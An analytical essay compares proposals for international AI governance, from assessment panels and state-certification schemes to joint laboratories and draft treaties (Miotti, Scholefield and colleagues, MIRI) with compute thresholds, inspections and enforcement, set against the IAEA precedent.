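The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues describe would bring experts together to assess, for example, how people could misuse advanced models, how regulation affects innovation and who benefits from the technology. Governments may have to act on some risks before harm occurs, and they are unlikely to act together while experts disagree about where AI is heading. The commission would therefore also encourage new research. It could hold workshops, publish research agendas and write a conceptual framework that gives researchers from different fields a common vocabulary, as IPBES did for biodiversity.

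The UN Panel now does the assessment part of this job but has less scope to promote new research. Some proposals would add practical services. In a 2023 paper summarised by Maas and Villalobos, Mulgan and others propose a Global AI Observatory that would keep a standard database of incidents and a registry of crucial AI systems, and offer governments model laws. The observatory could collect incident reports from volunteers and the press, but a complete registry would need national laws requiring developers to register their systems.

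Critics object that the science of AI risk is too immature for a body like the IPCC. Almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for one of its recent reports. Researchers on the risks of advanced AI had nothing comparable in 2023, and companies still hold much of the data. Ho and colleagues added that experts on a commission might find it harder to resist political pressure without an established discipline to draw on.

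They suggested that the speed of AI might call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative" panels instead. The Safety Report roughly fits that description, while the UN Panel has more political authority. Both groups published their first reports within months of starting work, so an assessment is evidently possible while the science is immature, although it can settle less. Both still lack data.

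### Certifying states instead of companies

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check whether they do. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed version, the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would audit states and leave companies to national regulators.

The idea comes mainly from aviation, shipping and finance. ICAO audits how well each government supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to meet the standards. Similarly, ports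 can detain or turn away ships from countries that neglect international shipping rules.

For AI, the scheme would have four steps:

1. A group of states founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each state adopts the standards in its own law and gives a regulator the means to enforce them.
3. The IAIO examines the law and the regulator's performance, and decides whether to certify the state.
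4. Certified states ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting advanced chips to those states.

Suppose Canada, Japan and the EU founded the IAIO, and a company in an uncertified country sold software for reading X-rays. Canada, Japan and the EU would each block the software under their own laws, without the IAIO examining it. A Japanese manufacturer that had built the software into a scanner would have to replace it before exporting the scanner to Canada. The software company would have a reason to ask its own government for stricter regulation.

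Trager and colleagues sketch three licences that the standards could require. The first would cover each model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the developer would have to describe the data, hardware and training procedure in advance. The second would cover the company itself and depend on its security and its record of compliance. The third would cover large data centres, for instance those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers training frontier models.

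The founders could also make applying the trade bans a condition of certification. Normally, each state hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a country that breaks the rules. With this condition, a state that failed to apply the bans would risk losing its own certificate, so states that wanted to avoid enforcement would have to organise a rule change. However, fewer states might agree to join at the start.

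### The legal basis of certification

According to Trager and colleagues, this arrangement would not require powers granted by treaty, because every ban would rest on national law. Of the precedents they cite, ICAO rests on a 1944 treaty, but FATF has no founding treaty and still persuades many non-members to adopt its standards, partly by publicly listing countries with weak controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a FATF-style arrangement for computing power, in which governments would agree on rules such as identity checks for cloud customers and review each other's compliance.

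Import bans would still have to comply with World Trade Organization rules, which allow exceptions for health and security but not disguised protection of domestic companies. A ban based on certificates that require clear standards and an independent audit would be easier to defend than one based on a government's own list of foreign suppliers it distrusts.

Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be part of the UN, an independent non-profit organisation or a public-private partnership. They would consider reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while keeping a voice for other countries. They also worry that some governments would use audits to learn a rival's secrets. Auditing a state's regulator rather than its companies reduces this danger because the IAIO's staff would not normally need to see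 a model. However, small states without capable regulators could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies directly.

Companies can seek certification without waiting for their governments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends certifying both a company's management system and its individual products. Existing networks help countries recognise each other's certifiers, but would have to extend this work to AI. Certified companies could save money by avoiding duplicate tests abroad. This approach depends on contracts and market demand, so a developer that saw no commercial benefit could ignore it.

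### Whether standards can keep up

Setting international standards is slow, and AI thresholds can become outdated quickly. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example of the training computation above which a model would need a licence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10²⁶, a hundred times more, as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

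If the threshold is raised so that regulators look only at the largest training runs, they will miss smaller models that are as capable as earlier frontier models. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about tenfold every two years.

The certification scheme partly addresses this objection. Because the IAIO would judge whether a national system achieves certain results, a regulator could change its tests without renegotiating an international text. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international organisation could work with faster expert groups. For example, the Network's guidance for evaluators could supply test methods, while the IAIO checked whether regulators used suitable ones. But an audit cannot show whether a regulator will cope with a new kind of model released months later, so the IAIO would need to repeat its audits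 often.

Getting countries to participate is a harder problem. A trade ban puts most pressure on countries that depend on the certified markets more than those markets depend on them. If the United States stayed outside, the members would have to ban products containing American AI, including many that their own companies use. They could exempt American products, but then other uncertified states would demand the same treatment. Trager and colleagues recognise that the scheme could unravel if a key market left.

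In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say the group could begin with "just a few major players" and let trade attract other states. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with enforcement linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. However, states may accept such enforcement mainly where they already agree, and the US government currently rejects global governance of AI. The scheme looks more likely to spread standards among countries that buy AI or host data centres than to bring in a reluctant state that develops frontier AI.

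Trager and colleagues exclude from their scheme systems built under the direct authority of a state for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect agreement on those to take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also leaves out defence, partly because many defence rules are unpublished and outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from no rule. International auditors would face the same difficulty if a company supplied one model to both hospitals and the army.

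### Joint laboratories

Supporters of joint laboratories often cite CERN, but they disagree about what such a laboratory should do. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would work to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and would study models that developers shared with it.

Other proposals concern AI development in general. Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence has called for a "CERN for AI" whose partners would freely share data and knowledge. LAION, a network that promotes open AI research, wants the United States and its allies to build a facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Charlotte Stix prefers a small European headquarters that would coordinate a network of existing laboratories. Miotti has proposed a far more centralized body, the Multilateral AGI Consortium,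 which would run the world's only advanced AI facility while states banned everyone else from training models above a certain size.

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It would begin with a pilot project, attract more money if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. The argument for pooling resources is largely about cost. Belfield calculated that if past trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of electricity, and investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could afford that alone, and Belfield thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than theirs. Access to scarce chips would encourage others to take part. Belfield acknowledges that the case would weaken if developers found a much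 cheaper way to train strong models.

### Who would own the results

CERN can hold patents and grant licences because its treaty gives it legal personality. The treaty also requires it to make its research results generally available. Ho and colleagues suggest that the AI Safety Project publish findings that matter for safety, and that its member states jointly own commercially valuable inventions or receive affordable licences to them. A laboratory without legal personality would have to assign its rights to one or more of the partners by contract.

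The International Space Station is another precedent. Each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it supplied, and the country responsible for a module applies its own patent law to inventions made there. The partners also waive most claims against each other for damage. A laboratory with data centres in several countries could divide its rights in the same way, although a single AI model trained across all of them would be hard to assign to one country.

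These precedents offer little help with model weights. A laboratory could not recall a dangerous model's weights after publishing them, and sending copies to twenty member states would create twenty places to steal them from. Keeping the only copy in one country would be safer, but that country's government would then have practical control, even if the founding agreement provided for joint ownership. The US order of June 2026 against foreign access to two Anthropic models shows the risk for America's partners. Belfield's allied laboratory would need guaranteed access for its members and a US law that prevented officials from overriding the guarantee.

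### Whether a joint laboratory would calm the race

A joint laboratory could speed up the competition it was meant to restrain. If the United States and its allies pooled their chips and researchers, China would face a stronger rival and would probably spend more on its own models. More money might also produce dangerous capabilities sooner.

Belfield's plan to absorb other frontier projects and then negotiate with adversaries addresses part of this objection, because fewer competing laboratories would have less reason to cut corners. But the joint laboratory would at first be one more competitor. Using it to end the race would be legally much harder than founding it, because governments would have to persuade private developers to join or stop, or pass new national laws to compel them.

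Ho and colleagues make a related argument for a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI. If its members could rely on the coalition's technology, they would have less to fear from falling behind a rival. This could work for middle-sized powers, but it is doubtful for the United States and China, which already have leading developers and each want to stay ahead of the other.

The AI Safety Project would largely avoid the problem if it did not train frontier models. Its main difficulties would be that developers might refuse to share their most valuable models, and that researchers who joined the project would leave the companies where their advice is most useful. Ho and colleagues answer that researchers could hold posts at both the project and a developer, and that the project could do many tests without copying a model. Research on a model's internal workings needs the weights, but older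 and less sensitive models may be good enough. Both answers are reasonable, though a researcher paid by a developer would have a conflict of interest when studying that developer's model.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would instead buy or develop AI for people whom commercial companies serve poorly. Guterres's Global Fund on AI would have a similar purpose. Ho and colleagues warn that countries also need education and infrastructure to benefit, and that the collaborative could spread dangerous models along with useful ones. They conclude that it would need a "clear mandate and purpose" so that its members understood which systems it could safely share. The founders of a public-private partnership could provide such a mandate, which would not have to be multilateral.

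### An agency that combines several tasks

In July 2026, as the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, had both worked on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Their agency would:

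- maintain a global evidence base
- support common standards for safety testing, model evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring
- help governments build the capacity to regulate
- provide a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks

Chesterman and Hall say the agency would not be a world government for AI and would not license every model. They do not rule out licensing a few dangerous models, but they do not propose it. Chesterman had earlier proposed a more ambitious agency of the same name. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, that agency would have policed a ban on weaponising AI, with gradually stronger enforcement, and investigated who was responsible for "rogue" systems. The 2026 version would require much less of states, and its founders could start without a universal treaty.

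The new agency would overlap with the UN Panel, which already gathers evidence, and the Network, which works on common tests. Chesterman and Hall reply that the agency would give the Network's efforts a "global home" and extend the benefits beyond wealthy states. This would matter most to countries outside the Network and less to the institutes with the best access to models, which might hesitate to share results with a much larger group.

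The forum for frontier risks would be the hardest part to build, because companies and governments would want immunity for the agency's files before they shared sensitive findings. Chesterman and Hall also argue that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority. Yet none of the four tasks would give the agency authority over a company, so it would have to rely on the national regulators it helped to strengthen.

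Jianyun Huang, a researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, considers treaty authority indispensable. Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) proposes a design for the Chinese-sponsored WAICO with binding safety standards, expert committees, a fund for technology transfer and a shared pool of computing power. A framework convention would come first. Separate protocols would then create specialised facilities, including one to evaluate frontier models, each with its own voting rules.

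Huang's design does not describe the founding agreement that 29 states signed in July. It also differs in emphasis from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), which recommends a system centred on the UN. The paper's main authors were Chinese researchers, and its international contributors included Hall.

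## Proposed bodies that inspect and can stop development

Some proposals would let an international body enter data centres and halt the training of an AI model, whereas the agency that Chesterman and Hall proposed in July 2026 would have no authority over AI companies. The proposals for a body with these powers borrow from the IAEA, which Guterres suggested as a model for AI in 2023. But the IAEA can inspect only where a state has agreed to it. It cannot close a reactor or fine a government, and it leaves punishment almost entirely to others.

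### What the IAEA may do

Safeguards are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under its statute, the IAEA may apply them to material it has supplied or, on request, to an arrangement between states or to one state's activities. It must also observe "the sovereign rights of States". Joining the agency therefore does not open a country's nuclear plants to inspection. Where safeguards apply, the statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material.

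The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) turned this voluntary system into a duty for most countries. Each member without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material on its territory. The state declares what it holds, and inspectors check the declaration using their own measurements, seals and camera recordings. At the end of 2024, 184 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had such an agreement in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

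The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, including the United States and China, have no such duty. They have made voluntary offers that let them choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on the items listed in their agreements, according to the IAEA.

A comprehensive agreement works well for material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. The IAEA's Board of Governors responded in 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The IAEA says it needs a protocol in force to give assurance that a country has no undeclared material. States may decline the protocol, and 47 of those with a comprehensive agreement had none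 in force at the end of 2024.

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can suspend technical assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights. These measures mean little to a government that no longer wants the agency's help. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country. The Board had found six cases of non-compliance by 2022, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022).

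### Reporting Iran to the Security Council

The latest case, Iran's, shows how slow reporting to the UN Security Council can be. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. Under the IAEA statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but doing so required a second resolution, which the Board passed only on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

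The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, but they have no veto on the Board, which decides by simple majority. They do have a veto in the Security Council, and on 17 September they used it against a US draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 members supported the draft (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The Council discussed the Board's report in October, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), an article by Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV.

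When the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the Council's permanent members were willing to act together. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers similar action unlikely now. The IAEA had the same powers in both years, so the difference came from relations between the permanent members. An AI agency with the IAEA's powers could establish that an American or Chinese company had broken the rules, but the company's government could then veto any penalty.

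### The 2023 forerunner: a cap on computation

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains one of the first complete drafts of a treaty to stop the development of dangerous AI. Its legal trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic.

Under Article II, states would ban any system that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop, whether civilian or military, and regulate systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, for instance by requiring outside audits and secure storage. Human-level AI would be illegal however little computation it needed. Article III provides for a review at least once a year, because better algorithms will reduce the computation needed to train dangerous systems. Under Article IV, governments would prepare and rehearse emergency plans to stop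 a training run or cut off access to a released model.

The draft is much weaker on enforcement. Under Article V, states would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later about admitting independent evaluators. Article VI would commit them to negotiate in good faith on an international agency, which could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Until then, governments would report suspected violations to the Security Council. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two countries with no frontier developers could bring it into force. Any party could leave with six months' notice.

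The ban also covers possessing and using existing systems. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's first joint test, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 38 times the limit. Anyone could download the model, so the parties would have had to find and delete an unknown number of copies. The two treaties drafted in 2025 focus on training, which is easier to observe.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

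Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a treaty of their own. It is conditional because companies could train models above a computation threshold as long as testers did not find the risk unacceptable. The treaty exists as a list of provisions and has no numbered articles:

- AI safety institutes set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it.
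- Public testers examine each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings.
- If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the states make sure that development pauses.
- Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
- Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation they use.
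- States check compliance through chip sales records, remote monitoring and inspections.

The treaty would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues say it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Their treaty would not exempt an international laboratory, whereas several earlier proposals would have let one joint project train models that were illegal elsewhere. They suggest an international institution could carry out the inspections, because states might suspect each other's inspectors of spying.

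The proposed treaty's summary describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development", but its provisions make states responsible for enforcing a pause. A government that disagreed with the institutes could therefore delay the pause. The treaty has no voting rule or other procedure for resolving disagreements among the institutes, and it sets no penalty for a state that lets a company continue development.

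The most sensitive tests require staff with security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. The US centre would therefore be the main judge of most frontier models, despite the doubts about its independence from the White House. The treaty could reduce this problem by requiring a second institute to confirm the results, but the US government would have to admit foreign testers.

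The burden of proof is also ambiguous. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. The text does not specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which may be the usual result. Britain's institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Evaluations cannot easily prove that a system is dangerous either. Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, points out that a model able to answer biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. A pause could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so the treaty would have to specify whether inconclusive tests require one.

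### The draft treaty from MIRI

The most far-reaching draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It would stop countries from building superintelligent AI. The draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. MIRI calls the treaty text an illustration and its numbers guesses, and admits that it has little expertise in international law.

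Articles I and II of the draft ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for that ability, the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the draft's computation limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to prove how much computation a developer had used, which is easier than proving its intent.

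Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). All parties would meet in a conference, and a 15-member Executive Council would take most decisions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so eight Council members could vote to send inspectors to a site in the United States or China over that country's objection. The agency's director general could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

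Article IV divides training runs into three bands:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report to the ISIA in advance, with all training code; the ISIA can monitor, refuse or pause the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless two-thirds of the Council approve an exemption |

If the ISIA did not respond within 30 days, that would count as approval, though it could extend its review. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to post-training, the further training of an existing model.

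Under Articles V to VII, states would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost around $500,000 in 2025) into facilities declared to the ISIA. The agency would monitor these facilities continuously, track new chips from the factory onward, and have chips switched off if it could not tell what they were being used for. Factories that it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

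The chip limit only partly supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, which leaves time for someone to notice. But they would reach the reporting threshold in about a week and the post-training limit in 73 days. Real training is less efficient and would take perhaps two or three times as long, but a developer with an undeclared cluster could still illegally improve an existing model within a year. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours, so occasional inspections would be useless there.

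Articles VIII and IX restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, and forbid people to publish or teach results in the banned categories. The agency could interview researchers and monitor where they live and work. Article X protects whistleblowers and allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but the members of the team would need its approval, so it could delay an inspection unless it had agreed to a list of inspectors in advance.

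Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's stronger rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because governments feared the political consequences of accusing each other. MIRI's Council could propose an inspection without waiting for a government to make an accusation.

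### Force and non-parties in MIRI's draft

If the Council found a violation, Article XI would let it require extra monitoring, make a state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A party could also take such action on its own initiative if it had credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

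The treaty's parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty, and could attack those countries' data centres as a last resort. States can generally control their own exports, subject to trade rules, so refusing to sell has a sound legal basis. Attacking data centres does not, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it describes self-defence as a response to an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to act before an imminent attack, but training a model would be hard to fit even into that wider definition.

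MIRI argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action, and compares the danger of a single superintelligence with that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Under the draft, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, and the attacker must state publicly when it will stop. Readers who accept MIRI's estimate of the danger may consider the risk of war acceptable. Others may see Article XII as the greatest danger in the treaty, because one nuclear power could use it to justify bombing another's data centres.

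Iran's response to the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025 is a practical reason for caution, because an attack on a data centre could similarly leave the ISIA knowing less than before about a country's remaining chips. The Arms Control Association, which regards the strikes as illegal, reports that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA afterwards. Iran has since allowed occasional visits to undamaged sites but kept inspectors out of the bombed ones, saying that safe access is impossible.

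Article XV requires a party to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. The state would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left. The NPT has no such condition, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. But a government determined to leave could refuse to give up its chips, and the other parties would again have to choose between sanctions and force.

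### The three treaties and the IAEA compared

| | IAEA safeguards | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nuclear material covered by a safeguards agreement | 10²¹ operations for regulation, 10²⁴ for a ban | Threshold set by the institutes | 10²² operations for reporting, 10²⁴ for a ban; more than 16 H100s for chip controls |
| Who inspects | IAEA staff | To be negotiated | Institutes for models; private auditors for security and governance; perhaps an international body for sites | ISIA staff |
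| Who decides | Board of Governors | Each state, until an agency exists | Institutes judge the risk; states enforce a pause | ISIA staff on training runs; Executive Council on inspections and violations |
| Penalty | Loss of assistance and membership rights; sanctions only through the Security Council | None specified | None specified | From extra monitoring to military action |
| Voting rule | Simple majority on the Board for most decisions | None specified | None specified | Simple majority on the Council for most decisions |
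| Exit | Three months' notice under the NPT | Six months' notice | None specified | Twelve months' notice, after giving up large chip clusters |

### A UN presence at frontier laboratories

The former UN official Gabriel Accascina makes a much more modest proposal in *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (PassBlue, July 2026), an opinion essay. He argues that the UN studies the effects of AI but has no technical staff where companies build it. He asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the assurance that Britain and the United States get from testing frontier models.

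Accascina would start with a small permanent evaluation unit. UN80, the Secretary-General's reform programme, would give it a mandate, and existing UN facilities such as the International Computing Centre would supply its resources. The unit would then invite companies to extend their agreements with the British and American institutes to include it. He thinks companies would accept because UN approval would help them win trust in other markets and avoid a separate arrangement with each country.

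The unit would need no treaty and could begin quickly if it found staff and money. But it would have even less bargaining power than Britain's AISI, which lost early access to some models that September when the White House intervened. If the White House hesitates to share models with a close ally, it is unlikely to want them shared with the UN. The unit might do better with models that are already public, which it could test in languages and settings that the national institutes neglect.

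Accascina cites the IAEA as proof that the UN system can do technical work inside sensitive facilities. IAEA inspectors enter most of those facilities because a treaty obliges the state to admit them, so the precedent supports a stronger body than the one he proposes. It also doesn't cover the hardest part of his task, which is establishing a UN presence at frontier AI laboratories, because that presence would be mostly in the United States and China. Those two countries choose which of their nuclear sites the IAEA may inspect.

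### Whether AI is enough like nuclear technology

Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to uranium, which inspectors can weigh and test for enrichment. Scholefield and colleagues cite research describing computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because few companies make the chips and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Satellites can spot these data centres, and customs records can help trace the hardware. Of the methods they review, Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible and monitoring devices built into chips the least. These devices need more research, and states might have to modify or withdraw chips already in use.

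A finished model is much harder to control because it is a file that someone can copy onto a portable drive, and it leaves nothing like the uranium traces that led to the finding against Iran. The same chips can also train a model or run one. To address this, MIRI's draft would allow the ISIA to rerun declared tasks at its own facility or limit the speed of connections between chips. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with centrifuges, which can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, but the inspectors can test what the centrifuges produce. According to the United Nations University, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board considers trusted verification potentially one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of frontier AI, but recognises that it is technically difficult and would meet resistance.

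AI also differs from nuclear material in who owns it. When the IAEA began work, the US government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and private companies could not own them until 1964. Companies already own most of the chips and models in the frontier AI industry, which makes inspection legally harder but not impossible. Inspectors already enter private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and US officials can seek a court warrant if a company refuses entry. MIRI's draft would demand much more than a visit, since a developer might have to hand over copies of its product, the model itself, during training.

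AI also changes faster than the nuclear industry. The Additional Protocol came 40 years after the IAEA was founded, and an amendment to the agency's statute needs acceptance by two-thirds of its members. MIRI's draft would let a majority of the Council change a threshold within days. Governments may dislike being bound by a rule they voted against, but many have accepted this under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for every party without further ratification.

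### Whether computation still shows how capable a model is

Supporters of computation thresholds describe them as an initial filter, since models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. Regulators can also estimate computation before training begins, when there is no model to test. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

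The link between training computation and capability has weakened. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, judging by the size of the model and its training data. V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which had needed more than ten times as much computation. A legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered Llama but not V3. Developers now also get more of their improvements from post-training and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

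Defenders have two main replies. The first is to set the threshold low and keep lowering it. The thresholds in the 2023 draft and MIRI's draft would both have covered V3. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend thresholds as a filter, recommend revising them as often as every couple of months. But repeatedly lowering the threshold would eventually bring much more ordinary computing under control. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability fell tenfold every two years, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the cost. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² after four years. Sixteen H100s could do that in about a week, and any further fall would take the model below MIRI's reporting threshold unless the ISIA lowered that threshold.

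The second reply, from MIRI, is to slow this decline by restricting the research that causes it. This is consistent, but the treaty would then have to cover ideas as well as data centres. Inspectors can find a building full of chips more easily than an algorithm on a blackboard, and a ban on publishing would also hinder scientists who want to make AI safer.

Scholefield and colleagues call computation thresholds a "necessary if imperfect" tool, and would let the institutes add other measures and examine each model before deciding on a pause. This seems a better use of a threshold than MIRI's draft, because a threshold set too low would lead to an unnecessary test rather than a possible ban on a harmless model. However, nobody would have to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A treaty could add a second trigger that applies to models of any size, such as a serious incident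 or an alarming test result.

### Which powers need a treaty

Accascina's evaluation unit, joint tests and voluntary incident reports from companies require only consent. States can also use satellite images and trade data to look for large data centres without permission.

National law can provide much of the power to compel companies. A parliament can require cloud companies to identify their customers, make chip sellers report sales, and give a regulator the power to inspect a developer or pause its training runs. Governments already restrict chip exports under their own laws. Several countries could pass most of the conditional treaty's provisions in parallel without signing anything, but any of them could repeal its law when a rival seemed to be catching up.

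A treaty is necessary when a state has to give up some of its freedom to decide, such as by keeping the relevant laws in force, admitting foreign inspectors against its wishes, obeying a council that has outvoted it, or surrendering chips before it withdraws from the treaty. An international order to pause a training run would also need a treaty, because it would bind the company only through its home state's law.

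Even a ratified treaty may not override a country's constitution. In the United States, courts could strike down a ban on publishing AI research as a violation of free speech, and the government would probably have to compensate companies whose chips it took. The power to inspect data centres and pause training is easier to defend there, because the law already allows similar controls on nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines.

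## Must the mandate come first?

States could set up an AI agency well before a treaty gave it the power to inspect data centres. Some writers on AI want governments to decide a body's tasks and powers at the start, while others would let a small group of states begin work and add powers later, and both sides can cite the IAEA as a precedent.

### The argument for a mandate first

Jianyun Huang, who proposed a treaty-based design for WAICO, argues in Völkerrechtsblog that international law created the IAEA when nuclear technology exposed the limits of national regulation, and that AI now needs a comparable institution with authority to monitor compliance. Campaigners for strict limits on AI also tend to begin with a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues note that the group PauseAI has proposed a treaty to establish an AI safety agency, and that Tolga Bilge has proposed one to establish a commission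 on AI safety and cooperation.

The argument has three premises:

- States share secrets and promise regular funding only when they have defined what a body may do with them.
- Experts and companies need legal protection, such as immunity from lawsuits and inviolable files, before they will work with a body on sensitive matters.
- A body without a joint mandate serves the government that hosts it.

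If all three are true, a body that starts without a mandate will have little confidential evidence, too few people to study it, and little trust abroad.

Some scholars add that states must first agree on the danger. Lawfare cites the view that founding the IAEA required "consensus around the credibility and definition of a global challenge". The atomic bombs of 1945 had made the danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI might threaten global security. On this view, negotiating a mandate is useful even if the negotiations fail, because they show governments how much they disagree.

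### The argument for building first

Chesterman and Hall argue that an AI agency need not begin as a universal treaty body. "Waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis", they write. They would let committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies start the work and build legitimacy over time. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would start without either if necessary.

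However, Chesterman and Hall also worry about hosts. In July 2026 they criticised Sam Altman's proposal for a US-led forum because it left out the UN, where every country has a seat. They want a small group, rather than a single government, to start the agency.

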